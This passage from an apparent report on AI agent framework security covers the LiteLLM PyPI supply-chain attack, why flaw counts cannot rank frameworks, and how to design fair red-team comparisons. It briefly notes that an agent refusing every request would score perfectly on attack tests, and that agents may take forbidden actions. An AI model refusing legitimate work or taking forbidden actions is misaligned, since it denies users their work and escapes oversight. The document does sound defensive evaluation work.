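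Many people could have installed LiteLLM without knowing it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended on it directly, and 88% of those allowed the poisoned versions. LM Market Cap's *LiteLLM PyPI Supply Chain Attack* (2026) names the frameworks CrewAI and DSPy among the affected projects. A developer who installed such a framework while the poisoned versions were available could have received the malware, but a copy installed earlier was safe unless someone updated it.

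LiteLLM's hosted service was unaffected, and so was its official container image, a ready-made package for running the gateway on one's own server. The image uses pinned versions, meaning its developers specify exactly which version of each component to install. As with n8n's Ni8mare flaw, hosted customers were safe without doing anything. But self-hosted users could also have protected themselves by pinning versions, which is free. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were instead taking the newest version automatically.

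The LiteLLM attack complicates the usual advice to update quickly, because it endangered people who installed a new version within hours. PyPI suggests waiting, for example for three days, before installing any new release, which would have prevented this attack. But slow updates left n8n's users exposed, and attackers reached Sysdig's Langflow decoys only 20 hours after a flaw became public. Security fixes therefore need an exception, which some update tools, such as Dependabot, make by default.

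LiteLLM stopped publishing, replaced its credentials and hired Google's Mandiant security team. Six days later, it released a clean version from a rebuilt system. It also adopted Trusted Publishers, a free PyPI feature that replaces long-lasting tokens with short-lived ones. A stolen token would have been much less useful if the project had adopted the feature earlier.

Even well-funded frameworks, such as Google's Python kit, depend on PyPI for distribution. PyPI relies partly on sponsors. Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security, supports the jobs of the two PyPI security specialists who worked with LiteLLM on its recovery.

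### Why counts of flaws can't rank frameworks

Counting CVEs or other published flaws is not a reliable way to compare how dangerous frameworks are. OpenClaw's maintainers published 535 in under four months, while AutoGPT had 29 entries in the public register by June 2026. But OpenClaw attracts far more attention from researchers, and the two figures come from different registers.

A low count of published flaws may mean that few people have looked for them, as with LangChain's core before LangGrinch. Better rewards for researchers would probably have raised that count while making the software safer.

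Projects also count flaws differently. LangGrinch was one entry although it affected 12 uses of the code, whereas IBM published 29 Langflow entries in a day. OpenClaw rejected more reports than it published, and a project with a broader definition of a flaw might have accepted some of them. Counts of ordinary bugs have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found 419 candidate reports for LangChain and 25 for LangGraph, although LangChain's basic agent now runs on LangGraph. They sampled the LangChain reports so that one framework would not dominate the results.

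Dividing the count by the number of users would not solve this, because download figures are unreliable and the registers leave out most unsafe settings and applications. For example, the LiteLLM attack would not raise the count of a framework that installed the malware for its users. The registers are still useful for checking whether a version has a known flaw.

A fairer comparison would run the same tasks in every framework with several models, since the best framework for one model may be a poor choice for another. *HarnessRisk* (2026) is a good template. Each of its 128 cases starts in a fresh sandbox, and the researchers run the whole set three times. They measure whether the agent completes its legitimate work as well as whether attacks succeed, because otherwise an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) adds a common way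 to give tasks to different frameworks, including Google's and OpenAI's kits, and record the results. It uses fixed rules to detect forbidden actions, which is more consistent than asking a model to judge them.

The comparison should also test each framework twice, first with the setup from its official beginner's guide and then with the same tools and permissions as the others. The difference between the results would show how much the defaults matter. Testers could also reject every approval request, as researchers did with the n8n workflows.

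Such a test needs many more runs than most researchers have used. If attacks succeeded 5% of the time in one framework and 10% in another, testers would need about 435 independent runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but Nguyen and Husain had 65.

Testing a new installation also can't show how well a maker looks after its users later. To judge that, a buyer would need to know how long the maker takes to fix serious flaws completely and how many installations have each fix a month after its release. The first figure would have shown Langflow's incomplete repairs, and the second would have shown how few of n8n's self-hosted users had installed the fix for Ni8mare.
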